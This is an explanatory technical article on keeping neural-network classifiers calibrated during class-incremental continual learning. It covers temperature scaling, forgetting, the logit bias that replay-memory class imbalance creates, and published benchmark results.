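# Keeping a classifier's confidence reliable while it learns a sequence of tasks

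## Confidence, calibration and learning tasks in sequence

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one class from a list. Many modern classifiers are neural networks, which also give each class a probability. The probability of the class that the network picks is its confidence. Users can trust this number only if the classifier is calibrated, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks without free access to the data of earlier tasks. Research combining calibration and continual learning is recent. Li, Piccoli and colleagues (2024) describe their paper, *Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, as the first empirical study of calibration methods in continual learning.

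*DATS* (Serra and Buettner, 2025), which proposes a calibration method for such models, gives an example from medicine. A hospital trains a network to recognise skin lesions in photographs. It starts with the most common kinds, such as melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles), and adds rarer ones, such as vascular lesions and dermatofibromas, as records accumulate. The model has to pass difficult cases to a doctor, and its confidence determines which ones. Suppose the hospital refers every image on which confidence falls below 0.8. If the model is calibrated, at least 80% of its remaining answers are right. If it is overconfident about one kind of lesion, its mistakes on that kind get confidence scores above 0.8 and no doctor looks at them.

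Such mistakes are common. Serra and Buettner trained a network on a public collection of 10,015 skin images in seven classes, divided into three tasks by class frequency. At the end of training, its accuracy averaged about 49% across the three tasks. A model that is wrong half the time can still be useful in a clinic, but only if clinicians can use its confidence to decide which predictions to trust and which to check.

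### From raw scores to confidence

For each input, the last layer of the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ is its probability. If the logits for nevus, vascular lesion and dermatofibroma are 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the network predicts nevus with confidence 0.844.

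*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), from which most later work takes its definitions, defines a model as perfectly calibrated when, for every value p between 0 and 1, a prediction made with confidence p has probability p of being correct. No finite test set can establish whether this holds, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions have the same value. In practice, researchers group predictions with similar confidence into bins and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy.

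A reliability diagram divides the confidence range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and plots the accuracy of the predictions in each bin. For a calibrated model, the bars follow the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and bars above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between a bar and the diagonal may come from a few predictions or from thousands.

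The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number and takes the size of the bins into account:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

In this formula n is the total number of predictions, |Bₘ| the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are right and conf(Bₘ) their average confidence. Take 100 predictions and three bins:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
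|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.090 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.115, or 11.5%. Most of it comes from the top bin, which holds most of the predictions and where the model is overconfident. In the bottom bin the model is underconfident, and because the formula takes absolute values, this gap adds to the error instead of offsetting the others. A cruder comparison of overall confidence (0.735) with overall accuracy (0.64) would give a gap of only 9.5 percentage points.

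ECE has known weaknesses, which is why other error measures exist. In *CalArena*, a large benchmark of calibration methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) point out that ECE is sensitive to design choices such as binning. They also note that a model that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies is roughly calibrated but useless, because it cannot tell one case from another. A classifier therefore needs to be accurate as well as calibrated.

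Modern networks tend to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues found an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a standard dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They could not establish a cause, but they linked the problem to large networks with little regularisation. The training loss offers a plausible mechanism. It is usually the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce this loss further only by raising its confidence. It then has the same raised confidence on new images, where it makes more mistakes.

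### Rescaling the logits

Post-hoc calibration leaves the trained network unchanged and corrects its output with a small function fitted on held-out data (labelled examples not used in training). The experiments in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* split the 600 images in each CIFAR-100 class into 450 for training, 50 for validation and 100 for the final test. Such a correction could be fitted on the 50 validation images per class.

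Temperature scaling, the simplest correction, divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 3, 1 and 0 from the skin example become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and confidence in "nevus" drops from 0.844 to 0.629. A temperature above 1 softens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class and accuracy don't change.

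To find T, one runs the held-out examples through the network, stores their logits and searches for the value that minimises the average negative log-likelihood. The search takes a fraction of a second. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that there is a single best T as long as the network misclassifies at least one held-out example. If it misclassifies none, the fit drives T towards zero and confidence towards 1. This can happen by chance with a small held-out set, and the correction then makes overconfidence worse. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same single parameter to test whether predicted probabilities vary too much or too little.

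Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so the logit zₖ becomes wₖzₖ + bₖ. Matrix scaling makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones plus an offset, written Wz + b. For 100 classes, temperature scaling fits one parameter, vector scaling 200 and matrix scaling 10,100.

Both larger corrections can change the predicted class. In the skin example, if vector scaling halves the logit for nevus and adds 1 to the logit for vascular lesion, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 2 and 0, and the prediction changes from nevus to vascular lesion. Whether this helps or harms accuracy depends on how well the fitted parameters suit later inputs. Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that preserves every prediction, so a more flexible method must be nonlinear to do the same.

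The extra parameters do not always help. On the CIFAR-100 network with an ECE of 16.5%, Guo and colleagues reduced the error to 1.3% with either temperature or vector scaling, but matrix scaling, which had 10,100 parameters to fit on only 5,000 validation images, raised it to 25.5%. In Berta and colleagues' later benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, plain matrix scaling barely improves on temperature scaling, and vector scaling does better than both. The best correction overall for more than two classes is a form of matrix scaling with penalties that depend on the number of classes and examples, which Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) designed in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* to prevent overfitting on limited data. How flexible a correction can be without overfitting thus depends on the held-out data and on how carefully the correction is fitted, and held-out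 data are scarce in continual learning.

All three corrections require that the held-out data resemble the inputs the model will receive later and that the network not change after the fit. Guo and colleagues state both conditions, assuming that training, validation and test data come from one distribution and keeping the network's parameters fixed while fitting. A classifier trained once and then used on similar inputs can meet these conditions, but a continual learner meets neither, because new tasks bring new data and each round of training changes the network.

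### Learning one task after another

The standard test bed is Split CIFAR-100, which divides the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, assign the classes to tasks at random and use 500 training and 100 test images per class. They train the network on one task at a time, with 5,000 images per task, and then test it on all 10,000 test images.

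What the network must do at test time depends on the setting. In class-incremental learning, it must choose among all the classes seen so far without being told which task an image comes from. In task-incremental learning, it is told the task and chooses only among that task's ten classes. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same but the inputs change, as when a driving system trained in sunshine moves on to rain and snow. Van de Ven and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that learns about cats and dogs and later about cows and horses. It has to tell a cat from a cow only in the class-incremental setting, although it never saw the two together in training. The hospital's model is also in this position, because it isn't told in which training round a lesion's class appeared.

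The simplest way to train on a sequence of tasks is fine-tuning, which continues training the current network on each new task's data alone. This causes forgetting, a drop in accuracy on earlier tasks. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss on the new task, and nothing in that loss keeps them near the values that suited earlier tasks (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated that the many small adjustments might mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. But experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that even a little training on new data wiped out much of what simple networks had learned. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

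Experience replay imitates this mixing. It keeps a replay memory, a small store of earlier training examples, and at each step trains on some of them alongside the new data. The network then minimises the sum of two losses, one on the current examples and one on the replayed ones. van de Ven and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning, replay with 100 stored images per class and joint training on all tasks at once, which serves as an upper target. Their networks reached the following accuracy on Split CIFAR-100:

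| Training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| Experience replay | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| Joint training | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

The 7.7% in the class-incremental column is consistent with a network that only ever answers with one of the ten newest classes. Such a network cannot score above 10%, because the last task supplies a tenth of the test images. The same study found a similar pattern on Split MNIST, a simpler benchmark that presents the ten handwritten digits in five pairs. Plain fine-tuning ended at 19.9%, almost exactly one task in five, so the network could in effect classify only the newest pair.

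Replay recovers much of the loss. It was the only strategy among the best performers in all three settings, whereas methods that only keep important parameters near their old values scored about 8% in the class-incremental setting. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that these methods give the network no chance to compare classes from different tasks. Replay still does worse than joint training. Li and colleagues, who used a larger network on the same benchmark, measured 40.4% with replay and 64.4% with joint training.

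A drop in accuracy would do less harm to users if confidence fell with it. There is no guarantee of that: according to *MT-CC* (2026), a recent paper on class-incremental calibration, accuracy and confidence change at different rates, so the gap between them varies from task to task. (Some class-incremental papers use "calibration" for correcting the internal features that a network computes for its classes, which is a different matter.)

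The replay memory also cannot serve as held-out data for fitting a correction. The network has trained on those images repeatedly, so it classifies them better than it classifies new images of the same classes, and a temperature fitted on them would be too low. Serra and Buettner, like Li and colleagues before them, therefore keep a separate calibration buffer of validation examples from each task, which they never use to train the network.

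## Why a correction fitted on the newest task fails on the earlier ones

A calibration buffer takes up storage, and privacy rules may forbid a hospital from keeping old patients' images. Without a buffer, the only held-out data after a round of training are labelled examples from the latest task, called the new-task validation set. The temperature is then fitted only to those examples, although the model will still receive inputs from every task.

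### What determines the temperature

The algebra of the fit is simpler with β = 1/T, so that scaling multiplies every logit by β. For n held-out examples, the average negative log-likelihood is

L(β) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ log Σₖ exp(β zᵢₖ) − β tᵢ ]

Here zᵢₖ is the logit of class k on example i, and tᵢ is the logit of that example's correct class. At the minimum the slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to β then gives the condition

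(1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ qᵢₖ zᵢₖ

where qᵢₖ is the probability of class k after scaling. The left side is the average logit of the correct class. The right side is what that average would be if the correct classes followed the scaled probabilities.

Only the right side depends on T. A higher T moves probability towards classes with lower logits, so the expected logit falls from near the average largest logit, when T is close to zero, towards the average of all logits. This explains why, as Mattei and Loureiro found, a held-out set without mistakes drives T towards zero. The left side then equals the average largest logit, which no positive T can reach. The opposite can happen with forgotten classes. If their logits have fallen below the average of all logits, no finite T is high enough, and the fit pushes all classes towards equal probability.

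In the skin example, the logits are 3 for nevus, 1 for vascular lesion and 0 for dermatofibroma. If ten held-out images all have these logits, and eight show nevi, one a vascular lesion and one a dermatofibroma, the average correct-class logit is (8 × 3 + 1 + 0) / 10 = 2.5. Without scaling, the expected logit is 2.65. A temperature of 1.21 lowers it to 2.5 and reduces confidence from 0.844 to 0.783. The new confidence is close to the accuracy of 0.8 but not equal to it, because the condition equates the expected logit with the average correct-class logit, not confidence with accuracy.

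The condition depends only on the logits and labels of the held-out examples, so two samples can give different temperatures for the same network. This hardly matters for a network trained on all classes together. *MT-CC* sorted CIFAR-100 test predictions into ten equal groups by logit margin (the difference between the two highest logits) and fitted a temperature to each group. For the jointly trained network, the best temperature was 1.98 in the group with the smallest margins and 2.10 in the group with the largest. For a network that had learned the same classes in ten tasks, it ranged from 1.58 to 3.82.

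### A worked example with two tasks

Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and the predicted class's logit is 4 higher than the other's on every image. Softmax depends only on this difference, so confidence is always 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) = 0.982. But accuracy is 0.95 on the new task and 0.60 on an old one.

On a sample with accuracy a, the average correct-class logit is 4a, because the correct class has logit 4 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. The expected logit is 4c, where c is the confidence after scaling. The condition for T thus reduces to c = a, and in this simple case the fit sets confidence equal to the accuracy on the sample. Solving for the temperature gives

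T = 4 / ln(a / (1 − a))

The table shows the outcome for each choice of held-out data. Positive gaps mean overconfidence, and the pooled ECE is calculated for equal numbers of test images from the two tasks.

| Fitted on | T | Confidence | Gap on new task (points) | Gap on old task (points) | Pooled ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0.982 | +3.2 | +38.2 | 20.7% |
| New task | 1.36 | 0.95 | 0 | +35 | 17.5% |
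| Old task | 9.9 | 0.60 | −35 | 0 | 17.5% |
| Equal parts of both | 3.2 | 0.775 | −17.5 | +17.5 | 0% |

Fitting the correction on the new task makes calibration look perfect on that task's validation set. On the old task, it reduces overconfidence only from 38.2 to 35 percentage points. A hospital that refers images to a doctor when confidence is below 0.8 would refer none of the old-task images, although the network gets 40% of them wrong.

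Fitting the temperature on equal parts of both tasks brings the pooled ECE to zero, because overall confidence and overall accuracy are both 0.775. But the network is still overconfident by 17.5 points on the earlier task and underconfident by 17.5 points on the new one. The same hospital would now refer every image, even those from the new task, which the network classifies correctly 95% of the time. The average of the two tasks' errors is 17.5 points for all three fits. With identical margins, a single temperature can only shift error from one task to the other, which is the argument for using several temperatures.

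As the number of old tasks grows, the temperature fitted on the newest task falls further below the best temperature for all tasks. If accuracy is 0.60 on every old task and 0.95 on the newest, the best temperature for all test images together is 3.2 after two tasks, 5.6 after five and 7.2 after ten, while fitting on the newest task's validation set gives 1.36 each time.

Hwang, Kim and Whang (2025) found this pattern in real networks. In *T-CIL*, a paper on calibration in class-incremental learning, they trained networks with experience replay on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. After each of the ten tasks, they fitted one temperature on validation data from the new task and another on test data from all tasks so far. The second fit uses test labels, so it serves only as a reference. The gap between the two temperatures grew with each further task,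 both because there were more old tasks and because the networks forgot them. On CIFAR-100, the difference in accuracy between new and old tasks rose from 38 percentage points after five tasks to 60 after ten.

Serra and Buettner fitted a separate temperature to each task's validation data at the end of training. The best temperature went up and down across the older tasks and fell for the most recent ones. A temperature that suits the newest task will therefore usually be too low for the earlier ones.

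### Missing data and stale corrections

In the worked example, the network stayed the same, and the correction failed because the held-out data covered the wrong task. A correction fitted on the right task can also fail if the network changes afterwards. Suppose the hospital calibrated its network on the old task when that task was new and accuracy on it was 0.95. The fit gave T = 1.36, which was right at the time. Later training lowered accuracy to 0.60 but left the margins at 4. The stored temperature still produces a confidence of 0.95, which is again 35 points too high.

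A stored temperature can become inaccurate even without forgetting, because it corrects logits of a certain size and further training can change their size. If later training keeps accuracy at 0.95 but doubles every margin to 8, T = 1.36 gives a confidence of 0.997.

Missing data and staleness need different fixes. Refitting the correction after every round of training prevents staleness, but the refit can only use the data on hand, which may all come from the new task. Keeping held-out examples from old tasks supplies the missing data, but they help only if the hospital runs them through the current network and refits the correction. A list of temperatures saved after each task would solve neither problem.

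Li and colleagues adapted post-hoc calibration to continual learning. Calibrating only after the last task would leave out all earlier tasks, because their validation data would be gone by then. They therefore calibrated the model after every task, using that task's validation data. They note that this does not guarantee that the model stays calibrated on data from earlier tasks.

Their argument is sound, but they did not measure staleness on its own. One experiment in *MT-CC* comes closer. The paper's method uses a small additional network to choose between two temperatures for each input. When the researchers kept this network from the previous task and refitted only the temperatures, the average ECE on CIFAR-100 was 4.8%, against 4.5% when they updated both. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so being one task out of date did little harm in that case. The experiment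 did not test a temperature that was nine tasks old.

### Why new-task data sometimes help anyway

Published results for temperature scaling fitted on new-task data alone vary widely, although it should help little if old tasks need much higher temperatures. The table gives ECE before and after this scaling, for networks trained with experience replay unless another method is listed.

| Study | Benchmark and training | ECE before | ECE after |
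|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 27.7% | 16.3% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 32.6% | 19.4% |
| Hwang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, expanding network | 22.4% | 6.2% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet, rescaled new-class logits | 11.0% | 13.2% |
| Serra and Buettner | CIFAR-10 | 30.8% | 27.9% |
| Serra and Buettner | CIFAR-100 | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Serra and Buettner | Tiny-ImageNet | 38.1% | 39.5% |
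| *MT-CC* | ImageNet, 5,000 replay images | 30.0% | 29.7% |
| *MT-CC* | ImageNet, 20,000 replay images | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Li and colleagues | Split CIFAR-100 | 38.4% | 23.7% |
| Li and colleagues | EuroSAT (satellite images) | 11.1% | 13.0% |

The correction probably fails because overconfidence on old tasks has two sources. Overfitting makes the network overconfident on any image it has not trained on, including new-task validation images, so a correction fitted on those images can address it. Forgetting adds overconfidence that does not appear on new-task images, so the fit cannot correct it.

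If the new-task accuracy in the worked example is 0.80 instead of 0.95, the network is clearly overconfident on the new task too. The fitted T is then 2.9, which shrinks the old-task gap from 38.2 to 20 points. If the new-task accuracy is 0.99, the network is slightly underconfident on the new task, and the fitted T is 0.87. This sharpens all probabilities and widens the old-task gap to 39 points. New-task scaling therefore helps on the old task to the extent that the network is overconfident on the new one, and does harm when the network is underconfident there.

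Serra and Buettner also report how scaling changed ECE on the last task alone. It rose by an average of 0.08 points on CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 1.9 over three runs, and by 0.55 points on Tiny-ImageNet. On these two datasets there was evidently little miscalibration to correct on the new task, and scaling did not improve overall calibration either. On CIFAR-10, last-task ECE fell by 1.1 points and overall ECE by 2.8.

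Serra and Buettner's networks may have been less overconfident on new images partly because of training length. They stopped training early according to a patience setting, whereas Hwang and colleagues trained for a fixed 200 passes over the data, which makes overfitting more likely. Replay memory does not explain the difference, because Serra and Buettner stored 4,000 CIFAR-100 images, twice as many as Hwang and colleagues, and still saw no gain.

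The two studies also average their errors differently. Serra and Buettner compute ECE for each task at the end of training and take the mean. Hwang and colleagues appear to test after each task on all classes learned so far, then average over these stages. The first stage, which has no old tasks, then counts as much as the last, and this makes new-task scaling look better. But averaging cannot be the whole explanation. *MT-CC* follows the training protocol of Hwang and colleagues and also averages over the sequence. It closely reproduces their CIFAR-100 result, with a drop from 27.6% to 16.1%, but finds no gain on ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and far more training images, so a modest network probably overfits it less and leaves less overconfidence for a new-task fit to remove.

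Scaling can improve calibration even when the validation set covers only a small share of the classes. In another *MT-CC* experiment, the network first learned 60 CIFAR-100 classes together and then the other 40 in steps of five. The new-task validation set at each of these later steps contained images from only five classes, but scaling on it still reduced the average ECE from 32.5% to 21.2%. This fits the overfitting explanation, since images from even a few classes can show how overconfident the network is on images it wasn't trained on.

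The way a network learns also affects how well the new task represents the old ones. The expanding network in the table freezes the parts that serve earlier tasks and adds new parts for each later one. It forgets less, and new-task scaling removed almost three quarters of its calibration error. The method that rescales the logits of new classes after training is at the other extreme. The rescaling is meant to stop the network from favouring those classes, but it also changes confidence on the images used for calibration. If it makes the network underconfident on them, the fitted temperature is too low for the earlier tasks, which would explain the worse result on Tiny-ImageNet.

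The figures from Li and colleagues need more caution. Their method leaves the fitted temperature in the network while it trains on the next task, which influences what the network learns, so the correction is not purely post-hoc. With replay on Split CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 40.4% to 23.2%, which temperature scaling of a finished network cannot cause. The drop in ECE from 38.4% to 23.7% is therefore between two different networks.

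More flexible corrections can make the network favour new classes even more. Vector scaling fits an offset for each class, and the new-task validation set contains no images from old classes, so the fit can reduce its loss by lowering the offsets of all old classes. When Li and colleagues tested replay on Split CIFAR-100, vector scaling on new-task data raised ECE from 38.4% to 50.1%, and matrix scaling raised it to 49.8%.

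### When the inputs change but the model does not

Calibration also gets worse under ordinary dataset shift, where a classifier that has finished training receives inputs unlike its training data, such as scans from a new machine. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), by Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues, is an early study of this problem. For years afterwards, most researchers still tested calibration methods on data that resembled the calibration set, and many of those who did study shift used artificially corrupted images.

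*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares calibration methods on 420 classifiers trained for eight tasks with realistic shifts, including changes of mammography scanner and tissue stain. Methods designed for shift did not necessarily do much better than simpler ones. For single models, adding a few images unrelated to the task (pictures of textures) to the calibration set helped most. Methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on unshifted data. The worked example shows the same trade-off, since raising T from 1.36 to 3.2 halves the calibration error on the old task but leaves the classifier underconfident on the new one.

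A fixed model's logits for a given image never change, so a correction that suited the original data still does. In continual learning, each round of training changes the logits for images from old tasks. But the developers of a continual learner once had labelled examples of every old task and could have kept some, whereas ordinary distribution shift may bring inputs that nobody foresaw.

Remedies for distribution shift do not reliably carry over to forgetting. In 2021, Christian Tomani and colleagues proposed perturbing the validation images before the fit, so that the network makes more mistakes and the temperature T rises. Roschewitz and colleagues note that this works only to the extent that the perturbations resemble the later shift. Forgetting lowers accuracy without any change in the images, so there is no particular reason for the perturbations to match its effects.

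Hwang and colleagues tried the perturbation method on new-task validation data. With replay, it reduced ECE on Tiny-ImageNet to 10.6%, compared with 19.4% for plain temperature scaling, but did no better than plain scaling on CIFAR-100. For the expanding network on CIFAR-100, it raised ECE to 52.2%, more than twice the uncorrected 22.4%. They could not apply it on CIFAR-10, where each task has only two classes and the network had learned them so well that the perturbations could not lower accuracy to the level the method requires.

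## How forgetting changes a model's confidence

When a network forgets a class, its confidence on images of that class usually falls much less than its accuracy. The network assigns many of these images to newer classes, often with high probability. One cause is that old classes make up only a small share of the recent training data.

### How training lowers the logits of old classes

For one training image, the slope of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1 if k is the correct class and pₖ otherwise. Training moves each logit against its slope, so every image raises the logit of its own class and lowers all the others. Suppose the image in the skin example, which the network classifies as a nevus with confidence 0.844, actually shows a vascular lesion. The slopes for nevus, vascular lesion and dermatofibroma are then 0.844, −0.886 and 0.042. The training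 step raises the logit for vascular lesion and lowers the one for nevus almost as strongly. The step changes weights that the network also uses for other images, so the logit for nevus can fall on pictures of nevi too.

If all classes are equally common in training, these pushes balance out. In class-incremental learning they don't, because images of the new classes far outnumber the stored images of old ones. In *Bypassing Logits Bias in Online Class-Incremental Learning with a Generative Framework*, Shen, Jie and colleagues (2022) measured this imbalance's effect on CIFAR-10 divided into five tasks of two classes. They trained a network with a replay memory of 1,000 images and averaged its logits over the test images after each task. The two newest classes had much higher logits than the older ones.

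Plain fine-tuning is the extreme case because the network sees no images of old classes, so every training step lowers their logits. The steps lower them less as the old classes' probabilities approach zero, but never raise them. *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that a fine-tuned network assigned every CIFAR-100 test image to one of the ten newest classes. With replay, the network still assigned about 38% of the test images to these classes, although only 10% belonged there. At least 28% of all test images were therefore from old classes but classified as new ones.

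### The offset from class frequencies

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The probability of class k for an image x is proportional to p(x|k), which measures how typical the image is of the class, times πₖ, the share of class k in the training data. A network that learns these probabilities exactly has the logits

zₖ = ln p(x|k) + ln πₖ + constant

Huang and colleagues start from this decomposition and point out that only πₖ changes from task to task, as long as the classes look the same over time. If all classes are equally common at test time, the term ln πₖ is a bias that gives each new class an advantage of ln(n_new / n_old) over each old class, where n is the number of training images per class. *D3Former* (2022), which proposes a network for incremental learning, notes that two values of π are enough when all old classes have the same number of stored images and all new classes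 have the same number of training images.

In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Hwang and colleagues, each class has 500 training images. About 50 of these go into the new-task validation set, leaving about 450 for training. The replay memory holds 2,000 images, which have to cover 90 old classes in the tenth task, or about 22 images per class. The offset is then ln(450/22) = 3.0.

If all classes were equally common, the correct probabilities for an image might be 0.8 for an old class and 0.2 for one new class. The class frequencies multiply the odds of the new class by 450/22, or about 20.5. The two values become 0.8 and 4.1, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.16 and 0.84. The network therefore predicts the new class with a confidence of 0.84, when it should predict the old class with a confidence of 0.8.

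Because the memory has a fixed size, it holds fewer images of each old class as the model learns more tasks. The table tracks the same image through the sequence.

| Task | Stored images per old class | Offset | Predicted class | Confidence | Correct probability | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 0.8 | Old | 0.64 | 0.80 | −16 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.5 | New | 0.53 | 0.20 | +33 |
| 5 | 50 | 2.2 | New | 0.69 | 0.20 | +49 |
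| 10 | 22 | 3.0 | New | 0.84 | 0.20 | +64 |

A small offset makes the network underconfident in a correct answer. Once the offset exceeds ln 4 (about 1.4), the network predicts the wrong class, and its confidence in that class rises as the offset grows.

These figures apply when training draws images at random from the new data and the memory combined. Many replay methods instead fill a fixed part of each training batch from the memory. Huang and colleagues, for example, combine 32 new images with 32 replayed ones. If the replayed half contains only old classes, in the tenth task ten new classes share one half of the batch and 90 old classes the other. Each new class is then nine times as common as each old one, so the offset is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. In the second task, each half holds ten classes, so there is no offset.

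An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports the view that class frequencies in the current batches matter more than the overall counts. They corrected for the offset during training, estimating class frequencies either from the current batches or from the whole data stream and memory. Final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 27.0% with the batch frequencies, 22.1% with the overall frequencies, and 19.4% without a correction.

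The formula is still an approximation. *Prior2Posterior* (2024), a paper on training data with very unequal class sizes, argues that the class frequencies a network has effectively learned can differ from the actual ones, and estimates the learned frequencies from the network's predictions. With replay, a network may also memorise its few stored examples of a class, and then it won't necessarily reproduce the probabilities in Bayes' rule. Hwang and colleagues' networks, for example, classified almost 100% of their stored images correctly.

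### Why a temperature cannot remove the offset

Temperature scaling can shrink a wrong class's lead but not reverse it. In the tenth task, the new class in the example leads by 3.0 − ln 4 = 1.6 in logits. Confidence in the new class falls from 0.83 to 0.69 with T = 2, and to 0.54 with T = 10. It stays above 0.5 at any temperature, although the correct probability is 0.2.

For a second image, the correct probabilities are 0.8 for the new class and 0.2 for the old one, but the offset raises confidence in the new class to 0.99. A temperature of 3.2 brings it back to 0.8, but at this temperature the network still assigns the first image to the wrong class with confidence 0.63. Subtracting 3.0 from the logit of the new class would correct the probabilities for both images, and some training methods make this kind of adjustment.

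*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) also treats these as separate problems, noting that post-hoc calibration can improve a model's probabilities but does not adapt them to a change in class frequencies. With many classes, a high temperature can still reduce the ECE by lowering average confidence to match average accuracy.

### Confidence and accuracy on each task

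For two datasets, Serra and Buettner plotted average confidence on each task at the end of training. Confidence was clearly highest on the latest task. Accuracy is usually highest on that task too, so this result alone does not show how well confidence matched accuracy.

*MT-CC* reports both quantities for the first task of each sequence, for networks trained with experience replay. The table shows how they changed as the networks learned further tasks.

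| Benchmark | Measured after | Accuracy on first task | Confidence on first task | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | First task | 98.8% | 96.1% | −2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Middle task | 72.7% | 92.1% | +19.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Last task | 20.4% | 91.4% | +71.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | First task | 85.6% | 92.6% | +7.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Middle task | 42.4% | 79.1% | +36.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Last task | 30.8% | 75.1% | +44.2 |
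| Tiny-ImageNet | First task | 70.6% | 88.5% | +17.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Middle task | 9.1% | 68.7% | +59.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Last task | 4.7% | 69.8% | +65.1 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 78 points and confidence by fewer than five. On the other two benchmarks, confidence fell by about 18 points, at most about a third as much as accuracy. In the second half of the Tiny-ImageNet sequence, accuracy on the first task halved while confidence rose slightly.

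The final gaps are in the order expected from the class frequencies. With random sampling from all available images, the offset in the last task would be about 5.2 on CIFAR-10, 3.8 on Tiny-ImageNet and 3.0 on CIFAR-100. But the three benchmarks also differ in images, number of classes and networks used, so the matching order is weak evidence.

The *MT-CC* experiments on ImageNet vary only the replay memory. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its expected calibration error (ECE). Otherwise, that sum is an upper limit on its average confidence. The figures are averages over the sequence of tasks.

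| Replay memory | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 images | 32.9% | 30.0% | 62.8% |
| 10,000 images | 41.2% | 22.5% | 63.7% |
| 20,000 images | 49.5% | 16.4% | 65.9% |

A larger memory raised accuracy by almost 17 points but, if the networks were overconfident throughout, it raised average confidence by only three. In the same experiment with iCaRL, a replay method that also trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 54.2%, while average confidence, under the same assumption, was 66.9%, 67.2% and 67.2%. A user who saw only the average confidence could hardly tell which network had forgotten more.

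Old tasks also differ from one another. *MT-CC* followed all ten CIFAR-100 tasks from their introduction to the end of training. The gaps generally widened, but at different rates, and they occasionally narrowed. At the end, the gaps were generally larger for the old tasks than for the newest. In the experiment that started with 60 classes, the network ended with high confidence on every task, although its accuracy varied widely.

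Class frequencies cannot explain the differences among old tasks, because old classes with the same number of stored images have the same offset. Some old classes may look more like later classes or depend more on features that later training changed. The published measurements do not separate these causes.

### Overconfidence grows with the logit margin

In a network trained on all classes together, accuracy usually rises with the logit margin (the lead of the highest logit over the second). *MT-CC* tested whether this also holds after continual learning. For a continually trained network and a jointly trained one, it sorted the CIFAR-100 test predictions into five equal groups by margin and compared confidence with accuracy in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew steadily from the smallest-margin group to the largest in the continually trained network, but not in the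 jointly trained one.

Their explanation is that forgetting lowers accuracy without reducing the margins in proportion. The class-frequency offset can contribute, because it adds directly to the margin when the highest logit belongs to a new class and the second highest to an old one. An old-class image can then be misclassified with a margin as large as those of correctly classified new-class images.

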